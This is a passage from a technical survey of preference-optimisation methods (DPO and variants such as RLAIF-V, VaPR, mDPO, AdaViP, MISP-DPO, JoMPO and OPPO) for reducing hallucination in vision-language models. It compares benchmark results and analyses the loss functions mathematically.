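RLAIF-V (2024) takes both answers from the model being trained. For example, the model might describe the boat twice, once with fishing poles and once without. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, checks each claim in the two descriptions: two men, a boat, a television, fishing poles. The description with fewer false claims becomes the chosen answer. This avoids the cost of a commercial model, and the model being trained would plausibly write either answer.

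The weakness is that the answer with fewer false claims may still contain some. If one description has three false claims and the other has one, the second is the chosen answer, and DPO may make its false claim more likely. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, from December 2025, addresses this by requiring a chosen answer with no detected hallucination. The method trains a classifier that takes the image, the question, a known good answer and the model's answer, and estimates the probability that the model's answer contains a hallucination.

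The model writes five answers to each prompt. If the classifier gives some answers a probability above 50% and others a probability below it, the answer with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. If all five are on the same side of 50%, the method drops the prompt. Including such prompts nearly doubled the amount of data but made the results worse. The response-level rate on Object HalBench rose from 13.7% to 19.0%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 65%.

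The classifier needed only 8,400 labelled answers. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labelled them by comparing each answer with the corresponding chosen answer from POVID, so any errors in POVID's answers can carry over to the classifier. DeepSeek-V3 also used MMHal-Bench's 0-to-6 rating scale, so the classifier learned a criterion close to the benchmark's own. This may help explain the good MMHal-Bench results.

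### Length, style and authorship

The policy can lower the DPO loss by learning any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Ideally, that feature is whether the answer matches the image. But if the rejected answers are usually longer, the policy can lower the loss without using the image, by making long answers less likely. It can also do so by favouring phrases typical of the chosen answers or the style of whoever wrote them.

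*Silkie* tests two such shortcuts on Qwen-VL-Chat. Always marking the longest answer as chosen lowered the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 2.59, and always marking GPT-4V's answer as chosen lowered it to 2.81. Using GPT-4V's actual ratings raised the score to 3.02, so its judgements contained more useful information than length or authorship alone.

Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers can make it hallucinate more. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their RLHF-V model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had learned to give as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to recognise as much in an image. This was supervised fine-tuning, but DPO could have the same effect if GPT-4V wrote the chosen answer in every pair.

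Authorship also complicates the evidence for on-policy answers. In the classifier study, replacing the model's own chosen answers with good answers from existing datasets raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 24.3%, with the same loss and no weighting of pairs. The study attributes the increase to the new answers being off-policy. But the chosen and rejected answers now also had different authors, so the policy could learn to tell them apart by style. Both explanations favour using the model's own answers, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

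In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) try to remove the shortcuts from planted errors. GPT-4o edits only the words that matter for the task and keeps the length and style the same. For the boat, "two men" might become "three men". GPT-4o receives the question, the good answer and the type of task, but not the image. A list of recently used replacements stops it from repeating the same changes. Half of the yes-or-no questions have "yes" as the right answer, because LLaVA's original training data favours "yes". The dataset has 30,000 pairs. People checked 500 of them and found that 97% met the criteria.

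Wadhawan and colleagues also measured how much the two answers differ in earlier datasets. In the table, "word edits" is the average number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. The last three columns give test scores, where higher is better, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 after training on each dataset. LLaVA-in-the-Wild has open-ended questions, and NaturalBench combines similar images and questions so that guessing from the words alone fails.

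| Dataset | Word edits | Length difference (tokens) | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | NaturalBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 69.8 | 13.5 | 83.5 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 70.1 | 13.1 | 86.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 73.1 | 12.9 | 78.9 |
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 76.2 | 14.5 | 85.4 |

VaPR has the best scores on the first two tests, but it has more pairs than POVID or RLAIF-V, and the other models' original developers trained them with different settings. The number of pairs probably doesn't explain all of VaPR's advantage, because LLaVA-1.5 already improved substantially with 3,000 of them. Supervised fine-tuning on VaPR's chosen answers lowered the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score to 64.0, so the improvement depends on the contrast with the rejected answers.

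A large difference in wording does not necessarily give the model a shortcut. The two answers in an RLAIF-V pair differ more than those in a POVID pair, yet RLAIF-V has the second-best score on open questions. Much of that difference is probably what Yu and colleagues call random variation, because the same model wrote both answers. Such variation slows learning but doesn't reveal which answer is the chosen one. Length is also a weaker clue in RLAIF-V, where the rejected answer is longer in 55% of pairs. In POVID it is longer in 76%, because planting an error often means adding words. The figure for VaPR is 79%, but its rejected answers are only about one token longer on average.

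During training on POVID, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward quickly reached 100%, while with VaPR it rose more slowly. Wadhawan and colleagues see the fast rise as a sign that the model was exploiting length and style in POVID. The rise fits that explanation, but pairs with obvious errors would produce the same curve.

VaPR helped newer models less, with an average improvement over ten tests of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Unlike AMBER and Object HalBench, none of the ten tests counts hallucinations in long descriptions. The method doesn't depend on GPT-4o, since pairs edited by the open model Qwen3-32B gave 99% of the performance of GPT-4o's pairs.

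### Giving some words more weight

In a long answer with one small error, most words say nothing about why the answer is worse. RLHF-V records which words the annotators changed, and Yu and colleagues use this to give the changed words more influence. They replace the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}.$$

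Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, $n$ is the number of tokens of each kind, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 4 of 64 tokens are corrections, then $N$ is 80, and the corrections have 25% of the total weight instead of 6%.

The gain over plain DPO was small. In the human evaluation, 55.5% of answers contained a hallucination with the weighting and 57.5% without it, a difference of three answers out of 146. The weighted version made fewer errors about positions but more about numbers.

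Besides emphasising certain words, the weighted version divides by $N$, which makes the margin much smaller. Suppose both answers have the token counts above, and the gap between their log-ratios is 6, all of it from the corrected words. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Yu and colleagues used, the margin is 3 in plain DPO but only 0.19 in the weighted version. The pair's weight in the gradient is then 0.05 and 0.45 respectively, so training with the weighted loss keeps widening the gap for much longer.

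Most datasets don't mark the decisive words, so later methods estimate which words those are. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the model's predictions for a clear and a blurred version of the image. Earlier methods of this kind gave more weight to words that the model already connects with the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues argue that the model has most to learn from the words it fails to connect with the image.

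Let $a_t$ be the actual token at position $t$ in an answer, and $\hat a_t$ the token the model would pick with the blurred image. The uncertainty is

$$u_t = \ell(\hat a_t) - \ell(a_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token (before the softmax) given the clear image. A high value means that the model still favours its guess when it can see the picture properly. Suppose the chosen answer says that one man is watching a "television", but the model prefers "fish" with either version of the image. The word "television" then gets extra weight, up to 1.3 times the normal amount for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. This applies only to the 40% of tokens whose scores benefit least from the clear image.

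In rejected answers, the method instead lowers the weight of the 40% of tokens that depend most on the image, to as little as 0.7. A false description of the boat still contains correct words such as "boat", and lowering their probability could weaken the model's existing ability to recognise what is in an image.

After plain DPO on RLHF-V's public dataset, which has since grown to 5,700 pairs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.9 on AMBER's Hal metric. The weighting lowered this to 17.4 and raised the MMHal-Bench rating from 2.26 to 2.82. The gains were smaller on RLAIF-V's 16,000 pairs, where Hal fell from 13.4 to 12.5 and the rating rose from 2.73 to 2.95. Zhang, Mao and colleagues don't report Cover, so it is unclear whether the descriptions also became less complete.

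Some of the improvement may come from larger training updates. The weights apply to the policy's log-probabilities but not to the reference model's, so the margin no longer starts at 0. Extra weight makes the chosen answer's total more negative, and reduced weight makes the rejected answer's total less negative. Both lower the margin, so pairs start with a gradient weight above 0.5. Giving the same weights to randomly selected tokens would show how much the selection matters.

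### Results on the same base model

The classifier study collects results for several of these methods on LLaVA-1.5. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench. Higher is better for Cover, and lower is better for the other two.

| Size | Method | Hal | Cover | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 61 |
| 7B | POVID | 28.6 | 50.1 | 56 |
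| 7B | HALVA | 32.2 | 53.0 | 54 |
| 7B | HA-DPO | 35.6 | 52.1 | 65 |
| 7B | RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 38 |
| 7B | Classifier | 13.6 | 48.6 | 30 |
| 13B | None | 31.8 | 51.9 | 52 |
| 13B | HALVA | 30.4 | 52.6 | 45 |
| 13B | HSA-DPO | 13.4 | 47.3 | 48 |
| 13B | Classifier | 12.8 | 47.9 | 25 |

For the smaller model, the two methods that use the model's own answers perform much better. HSA-DPO, which uses rewritten answers, comes close to the classifier method on Hal, so a model can score low on Hal without writing the chosen answer itself. But HSA-DPO's MMHal-Bench rate is much higher. All three methods that greatly reduce Hal also lower Cover, while HALVA raises Cover but barely changes Hal.

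The methods in the table share a base model but differ in the number of pairs, the prompts and the loss. RLHF-V is missing from the table because Yu and colleagues built it on Muffin. Later papers list a version of it under the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with a Hal score of 25.1. Silkie isn't directly comparable either, because it is based on Qwen-VL-Chat.

Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, because scores for the same method vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues list a Hal score of 34.3 for POVID, compared with 28.6 in this table. The gap is larger on Object HalBench, where the response-level rate is 50.7% in their paper and 36.7% in the classifier study. POVID clearly reduces hallucination according to the lower figures but has little effect according to the higher ones.

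The closest comparison of two routes comes from Zhang, Mao and colleagues, who trained the same model with plain DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections and on RLAIF-V's pairs. Hal was 22.9 with RLHF-V and 13.4 with RLAIF-V, and the MMHal-Bench hallucination rates were 60% and 38% respectively. But RLAIF-V has almost three times as many pairs, which may account for part of the gap.

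## Preference pairs that differ in the image

A model can learn from answer pairs without using the images. Wang and colleagues ran DPO on Bunny, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 pairs from the Silkie dataset. They trained it once with the images and once without them, and the two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench.

### Why the loss permits this

In an answer pair, both log-ratios contain the same image. Suppose training changes the log-probability of each answer by an amount $f(q, y)$ that depends on the question and the answer but not on the image. The margin is then

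$$\beta\big[f(q, y_w) - f(q, y_l)\big],$$

and the policy can make it as large as it likes by using the clues in length and style that the previous section described. In the example of the boat, it could also learn that descriptions of small boats shouldn't mention fishing poles. That lowers the loss, but it also makes the model less likely to mention fishing poles when they are really there.

The trained model still uses the image in whatever way the reference model did, because its log-probabilities are the reference model's plus $f$, and only $f$ ignores the image. The experiment is also limited to one small model and one test with 96 questions.

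A second piece of evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who measured the gap between the normalised log-probabilities of accurate and hallucinated answers before and after DPO. DPO widened the gap by 0.44 with the image in the input and by 0.53 without it, so the preference DPO added for accurate answers was at least as strong without the image.

### The input pair

Wang and colleagues therefore add pairs in which the question and the answer stay the same and the image changes. Let $m_w$ be the true image, $m_l$ a damaged version of it, and $s(m)$ the implicit reward of the chosen answer given image $m$:

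$$s(m) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{input}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(m_w) - s(m_l)\big).$$

With these pairs, a change to the policy that ignores the image adds the same $\beta f(q, y_w)$ to both rewards, so the margin stays at 0 and the loss stays at $\log 2 = 0.693$. The policy can lower this loss only by making the answer's probability depend more on the image than it does in the reference model.

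Suppose the reference model gives the correct description of the boat a log-probability of −40 with the true image and −52 with a damaged one. As with answer pairs, this initial difference doesn't affect the starting loss. If training moves the values to −37 and −55, the log-ratios are +3 and −3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.6. The policy could reach the same margin by leaving the first value at −40 and lowering the second to −58. It would then have learned only when to avoid this description, which is useful if the model will see images like the damaged one in practice.

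The derivation of DPO doesn't strictly cover this loss, because the normalising term differs between the two images (discussed in the next section). But the loss helped a lot in Wang and colleagues' tests of their method, mDPO, which adds the input-pair loss and an anchor term to the ordinary DPO loss. Bunny's MMHal-Bench rating was 2.28 with DPO, 2.96 with mDPO, and 2.36 when they kept the anchor but left out the input-pair loss.

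The model trained with mDPO also described less of each image. Its Cover score on AMBER was 67.4, compared with 74.1 for DPO, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from mentioning fewer objects.

### Why a random image is too easy

The simplest choice of rejected image is another photograph from the dataset. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, this gave an MMHal-Bench rating of 2.81, while a random crop of the true image gave 2.96.

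The margin starts at 0 for any rejected image, so the difference comes from how much the policy has to learn to increase it. If the answer describes two men in a boat and the rejected image shows a kitchen, the policy can separate the two images by their general topic. Suppose it learns to lower the log-probability of every token by 0.5 when the topic doesn't fit. For a 40-token answer, the log-ratio with the kitchen falls to −20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 2 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy has learned nothing about televisions or fishing poles.

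If the rejected image is identical except that the television is missing, the loss raises the probability of the word "boat" given the true image and lowers it given the edited one. These pushes largely cancel because the boat looks the same in both images, but they don't cancel for "television", where the evidence differs. This resembles an answer pair in which the answers differ by a single detail.

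The mDPO paper does not make clear how much of the image its crop removes. One passage suggests that the rejected image keeps up to 20% of the original, while another describes erasing parts of it. If the crop keeps 20%, most of the evidence for the answer is gone. If it removes 20%, most of the answer is usually still correct for the rejected image, and the loss penalises the model for giving it.

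Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, take the crop to preserve most of the image. They compared five kinds of rejected image on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with the same loss each time:

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench rating | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar photograph with one main difference | 2.44 | 50.0 |
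| Crop | 2.42 | 50.0 |
| Original with heavy noise | 2.39 | 51.5 |
| Black image | 2.39 | 52.5 |
| Random photograph | 2.35 | 53.3 |

The random photograph again comes last. But the hallucination rates differ by at most about three answers out of 96, so this test gives little reason to prefer one kind of damage over another. The methods below all choose the image more carefully, but most also change the loss, so it is hard to say how much the choice of image contributes.

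### Removing an object

AdaViP, by Lu and colleagues, removes one object from the photograph and leaves the rest intact. It uses a chain of existing image models:

1. A tagging model lists the objects in the image.
2. A detector draws a box around each one, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
3. An inpainting model deletes the object and fills the hole with plausible background. This produces one edited image per object.
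4. CLIP scores how well each edited image matches the sentences of the chosen answer. The image with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.

The last step is to look for the object that matters most to the answer. In one of the paper's examples, this is a frisbee. For the boat, it might well be the television.

To train LLaVA-1.5 with AdaViP, Lu and colleagues added an edited image to each of RLAIF-V's answer pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 52.2% before training, 19.9% with DPO and 6.3% with AdaViP. The drop from 52.2% to 6.3% is a reduction of 88%. The abstract gives the reduction as 93.7%, which is actually the share of answers without a hallucination. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 42% with DPO and 28% with AdaViP. For the 13-billion-parameter model, AdaViP also did better than DPO on Object HalBench,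 but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher, at 34% compared with 30%.

These gains depend on how the loss combines the pairs. Weighting answer pairs and input pairs equally lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, while AdaViP's adaptive weighting raised it (see the section on $\beta$). Even on questions about whether an object is present, which the edited images should help with most, equal weighting lowered the F1 score (which combines missed objects and false alarms) from 90.3 to 85.1, while adaptive weighting raised it to 97.8.

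Lu and colleagues didn't try crops or random photographs with the adaptive loss, so the value of removing objects precisely remains untested. They also don't report Cover on AMBER. AdaViP's CHAIR score on that benchmark is very low, at 1.8, but a model could also achieve this by naming only the most obvious objects.

The same idea appears in medicine, where the important content is often a small part of the image. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) pairs a clean image with a copy in which the lesion has been corrupted.

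### Several rejected images at once

A single rejected image can teach the policy to avoid only one kind of mistake. If the true image shows a red apple and the rejected one a green apple, the policy learns about colour but not about pears. MISP-DPO, the method of *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore uses three rejected images, $m_1$ to $m_3$, and asks the policy to rank the true one above them all:

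$$-\log \frac{e^{s(m_w)}}{e^{s(m_w)} + e^{s(m_1)} + e^{s(m_2)} + e^{s(m_3)}}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. At the start all four rewards are 0, the true image has a probability of 25%, and the loss is $\log 4 = 1.39$. As in AdaViP, the gradient pushes hardest against the rejected option with the highest implicit reward. If the three rejected images have rewards of 0, −1 and −2, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the downward push. An easy image therefore soon contributes little to the gradient, and the model keeps learning from the harder ones.

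The rejected images are real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The method represents each photograph, together with the question, as a vector built from CLIP's output and subtracts it from the vector for the true image. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a vector from a few active components, which ideally correspond to recognisable features such as an object or a colour. The method favours photographs whose difference activates these components strongly or is hard to rebuild. It picks three, one at a time, with a bonus for differing from those already picked. For a picture of a fruit cake, it picked sandwiches, cakes with different decorations, and scenes in which a cake was present but not the main subject.

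The training data were RLHF-V's public pairs. The table shows hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (lower is better) and accuracy on HallusionBench (higher is better), both in per cent. "Random" uses the same framework with three randomly chosen photographs.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | Random | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MMHal-Bench | 51.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | HallusionBench | 47.7 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
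| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MMHal-Bench | 18.1 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | HallusionBench | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | MMHal-Bench | 22.3 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | HallusionBench | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.5 |

The selected images beat the random ones in every row, which supports the claim that random photographs are too easy. The advantage over plain DPO is smaller, at five answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench for two of the models and none for the third. MISP-DPO's headline result is an average improvement of 30% over the untrained model for LLaVA-1.5, but DPO alone achieves 21%. That average also gives a lot of weight to scores that started low. One HallusionBench score rose from 12.3 to 24.8, which counts as a gain of about 100%.

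Three rejected images worked better than one or two, but five lowered the HallusionBench score. Choosing the three most similar photographs worked less well than choosing a varied set. With the smaller Qwen model, the similar photographs gave a hallucination rate of 19.8% on MMHal-Bench, even higher than the rate with random photographs.

In this comparison, mDPO did worse than DPO on all three models, with an average improvement of only 0.2% on LLaVA-1.5. This is weaker evidence against using a single damaged image than it appears, because mDPO ran with its original $\beta$ of 0.1, while MISP-DPO used 0.5. In the same study, 0.1 was clearly too low for MISP-DPO, and it may have been too low for mDPO on these data as well.

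### Two images that swap roles

Kim and Yoon searched about 17 million images for pairs of real photographs that CLIP rates as nearly identical (a similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, rates as clearly different (below 0.6). LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP as its encoder, so it is likely to miss these differences. In one pair, the same kind of butterfly sits on orange flowers, facing right in one photograph and left in the other. GPT-4o identified the main difference in each pair and wrote a question with a different answer for each image, which produced about 5,000 examples.

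Each answer is now correct for one image and wrong for the other. Kim and Yoon's method, JoMPO, uses both answer pairs: "facing right" is the chosen answer for the first photograph and the rejected answer for the second. This is enough to remove the incentive to learn from the words. If the policy raises "facing right" by the same amount for both images, one margin grows and the other shrinks equally. If the first margin is $z$, the two losses then sum to $-\log \sigma(z) - \log \sigma(-z)$, which is lowest at $z = 0$. $Z$ still cancels because both answers in each pair share an image.

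JoMPO then adds a ranking of three inputs for each answer:

$$s(\text{matching image}) > s(\text{no image}) > s(\text{other image}).$$

The answer's implicit reward should be highest with the matching image, lower with no image, and lowest with the contradicting image. The loss uses the Plackett-Luce formula again.

Kim and Yoon trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same 5,000 examples with plain DPO, with DPO plus cropped images, and with JoMPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 28.3%, 26.0% and 12.3% respectively, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 52%, 50% and 43%. Adding cropped images therefore improved DPO only slightly on these data. Leaving out the ranking raised JoMPO's Hal score on AMBER from 20.8 to 24.0. Leaving out the swapped roles raised the Hal score only to 21.3, but lowered the MMHal-Bench rating from 2.77 to 2.55.

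The model's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 63.7% on ScienceQA, a separate test with many questions that need knowledge more than an image. Kim and Yoon fine-tuned the model before applying JoMPO, so comparisons with the original LLaVA-1.5 include the effect of that step.

### A clearer image as the better one

In all the methods so far, the original photograph is the better input. OPPO, published by Zou and colleagues in June 2026, also creates an improved version of the photograph. The idea came from looking at where models direct their attention. When a model made a mistake, such as reading the bus number 727 as 720, its attention was often on the right part of the picture. When Zou and colleagues magnified the regions that received the most attention, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 49.3% to 58.1% without any training. They concluded that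 the model often finds the evidence but doesn't rely on it enough.

OPPO uses three views of each photograph: a warped one, $m_+$, that magnifies the relevant region, the original $m$, and a version $m_-$ with heavy noise. The chosen answer stays the same, and the loss asks for its implicit reward to fall from one view to the next:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(m_+) - s(m)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s(m) - s(m_-)\big).$$

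The method allows a different $\beta$ for each term, but 0.1 for both worked best in the paper's tests. The full loss also includes ordinary DPO on answer pairs and two terms that focus on the decisive words and limit drift at each token.

A possible weakness is that the original photograph is the rejected input in the first term and the preferred one in the second. At the start of training, the two terms' pushes on $s(m)$ cancel exactly. If the policy learns to recognise the noisy view faster than the magnified one, which seems likely, the second term's push shrinks first and the net push on the original turns negative. Users will mostly supply ordinary photographs, so the DPO term has to offset this negative push.

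Even so, OPPO's results are good. On LLaVA-1.5, Hal was 34.5 with DPO, 24.5 with mDPO and 14.9 with OPPO. CHiP, which combines an input-pair loss with extra losses on parts of the answer, reached 19.9. The comparison with mDPO may not be quite fair. Its AMBER scores are identical to those Kim and Yoon list for the earlier mDPO model, so they may come from that model, which was trained on different data. On Qwen2.5-VL the differences were much smaller, with Hal at 20.5 for DPO, 20.8 for mDPO and 19.2 for OPPO.

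LLaVA-NeXT included a false object in 9.0% of its descriptions with DPO and 4.3% with OPPO. The rate returned to 9.0% when Zou and colleagues removed OPPO's ranking of the three views, and it was 7.5% when they kept the ranking but shifted the magnified region at random. So magnifying the right region matters, though even the shifted region gave a slightly lower rate than mDPO's 8.7%.

### Seeing more or saying less

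Each cell in the table gives AMBER's Hal score (lower is better) and then its Cover score (higher is better). Together they help show whether these methods make better use of the image or just mention fewer things. In the column for damaged images, the JoMPO rows show DPO plus crops, and the OPPO rows show mDPO.

| Model | Method | Before | DPO | Damaged image | JoMPO or OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
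| LLaVA-1.5 7B | JoMPO | 34.7 / 51.6 | 26.8 / 59.0 | 23.0 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 58.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | JoMPO | 31.8 / 51.9 | 27.8 / 58.4 | 23.4 / 56.7 | 24.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | JoMPO | 54.5 / 72.1 | – | – | 23.5 / 62.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | OPPO | 40.4 / 50.1 | 34.5 / 55.5 | 24.5 / 52.4 | 14.9 / 59.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | OPPO | 49.7 / 61.1 | 38.3 / 61.2 | 28.6 / 57.9 | 26.4 / 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | OPPO | 21.1 / 54.6 | 20.5 / 54.9 | 20.8 / 54.7 | 19.2 / 55.8 |

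Crops and noise lower Cover relative to DPO in every row with both figures, as mDPO did with Bunny, so part of their benefit comes from the models saying less. JoMPO and OPPO mostly avoid this on LLaVA-1.5, where the trained models mention more of the real objects than before training and still hallucinate less.

Qwen2-VL is the clear exception, with a loss of 10 points of Cover. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose a description mentions $n$ objects and each is false with probability $c$, independently of the others. The share of descriptions with at least one false object is then $1 - (1 - c)^n$. If $c$ is the CHAIR score (6.8% before JoMPO and 4.3% after), Qwen2-VL's Hal scores imply that $n$ fell from about 11 to 6. If the model had kept mentioning 11 objects at the new error rate, Hal would have been about 39 instead of 23.5, so roughly half of the improvement comes from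 mentioning fewer objects. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the same calculation gives between 5 and 6 objects both before and after JoMPO, so the whole improvement comes from the lower error rate. These counts are approximate because false objects tend to occur together in practice.

The three models' Cover scores were between 52 and 72 before JoMPO and about 60 afterwards. The models have probably adopted the level of detail in GPT-4o's answers. If so, whether a model says more or less after training depends largely on how detailed its original descriptions were compared with those answers, and training on input pairs does not necessarily lower Cover.

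A model can still lower its error rate by leaving out doubtful objects, so tests that require an answer better measure whether it uses the image more. Gains on these tests are small. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.4% with DPO, whether or not crops were added, and 82.8% with JoMPO. On POPE, OPPO beat DPO by 0.3 points for the same model. MISP-DPO's advantage was between 0.3 and 1 point on MMVP, which asks about pairs of images that CLIP confuses. These methods seem to make models better at judging which of their likely statements the image supports, but not to help them recognise much that they previously missed.

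Preference training can even make a model worse at reading fine detail. On KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images, Zou and colleagues' base model had an accuracy of 43.5%, which fell to 29.0% with DPO, 27.8% with mDPO and 31.6% with OPPO. They attribute the drop partly to the test's long instructions, which a small model may follow less well after this kind of training. Accuracy fell about as much with plain DPO as with mDPO, so input pairs are probably not the main cause, but they didn't prevent the drop either.

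## The normalising term that does not cancel when the image changes

The normalising term $Z$ cancels in an answer pair because both answers share an image and a question. The two sides of an input pair have different images and therefore different values of $Z$. mDPO's input-pair loss and the later losses that compare images leave out both values anyway. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* objected to this omission in 2025 and proposed an alternative called SymMPO.

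### What is left over

Write $m$ and $m'$ for the two images. Taking the formula for the reward from the derivation of DPO and subtracting one image's reward from the other's gives

$$r(m, q, y) - r(m', q, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m', q)} + \beta \log \frac{Z(m, q)}{Z(m', q)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry formula requires all the terms on the right-hand side, but the input-pair loss includes only the first two. MISP-DPO, from *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, ranks four images at once, so it omits four different values of the normalising term $Z$.

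$Z(m, q)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that the reference model gives about image $m$. It is large if the reference model already tends to answer well. The value of $\beta \log Z$ lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards. If the rewards for both images use the same scale, the leftover term mostly reflects how much better the reference model does on one image than on the other.

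### Two apples

Suppose the question is what colour the apple is, and the only possible answers are "red" and "green". One image shows a red apple and the other a green one. The right colour earns a reward of 1 and the wrong colour 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, $e^{r/\beta}$ is 7.39 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. The reference model has a language prior in favour of "red", which it says with probability 0.9 for the red apple and 0.7 for the green one. Then

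$$Z_{\text{red apple}} = 0.9 \times 7.39 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.75, \qquad Z_{\text{green apple}} = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 7.39 = 2.92.$$

| | Red apple | Green apple |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability of "red" | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Optimal policy's probability of "red" | 0.985 | 0.240 |
| Implicit reward of "red" | 0.045 | −0.535 |
| Implicit reward of "green" | −0.955 | 0.465 |

The true reward of "red" is 1 higher for the red apple than for the green one, but the optimal policy's implicit rewards differ by only 0.58. The missing 0.42 is the dropped term, $0.5 \log(6.75/2.92)$. For "green", the difference is too large, at 1.42 instead of 1. Within each column, the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by exactly 1, so answer pairs don't have this problem.

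Suppose people decide which apple fits the answer "red", and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Then 73% choose the red apple, and the input-pair loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. To raise the difference from 0.58 to 1, the policy would have to answer "red" for the green apple about 10% of the time instead of 24%. This would make the policy more accurate but move it further from the reference model than the optimum of the RLHF objective at this $\beta$. For "green", the same loss would stop the policy short of its optimum.

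### Why answer pairs cannot supply the missing number

As Rafailov and colleagues showed (see the section on the loss), answer pairs determine rewards only up to an added amount that depends on the input. For example, adding 5 to every reward for the green apple would fit the answer pairs equally well, however many there were. But the answer "red" would then have a reward of 5 with the green apple and only 1 with the red apple, so a comparison across images would wrongly favour the green apple.

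DPO settles this by using the version of the reward for which $Z = 1$ for every input. This is the only version in which the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also points out. A more charitable reading of the input-pair loss is therefore that it treats the label as a comparison of $r - \beta \log Z$, which is roughly how much better an answer is than what the reference model usually says about that image. On this reading the loss omits no term, and 0.58 is the correct difference for "red". But this requires an extra assumption about what the labels mean, which the derivation of DPO doesn't provide.

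The labels don't help decide between the two readings, because the method treats the original image as the winner without anyone comparing the images. For text, people have compared across inputs. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), annotators compared combinations of an instruction and an answer, and training on their preferences beat DPO by 5.2 points of win rate on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) also contrasts answers to different prompts. So comparing across inputs can be useful even though DPO's derivation doesn't cover it.

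### The effect on training

Let $u$ be the part of the margin that the input-pair loss includes, and $c = \beta \log \frac{Z(m, q)}{Z(m', q)}$ the part it leaves out. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* derives the gradient with and without $c$. For a given reward, $c$ doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so including it changes the weight on the pair's gradient from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(-(u + c))$, but not the gradient's direction.

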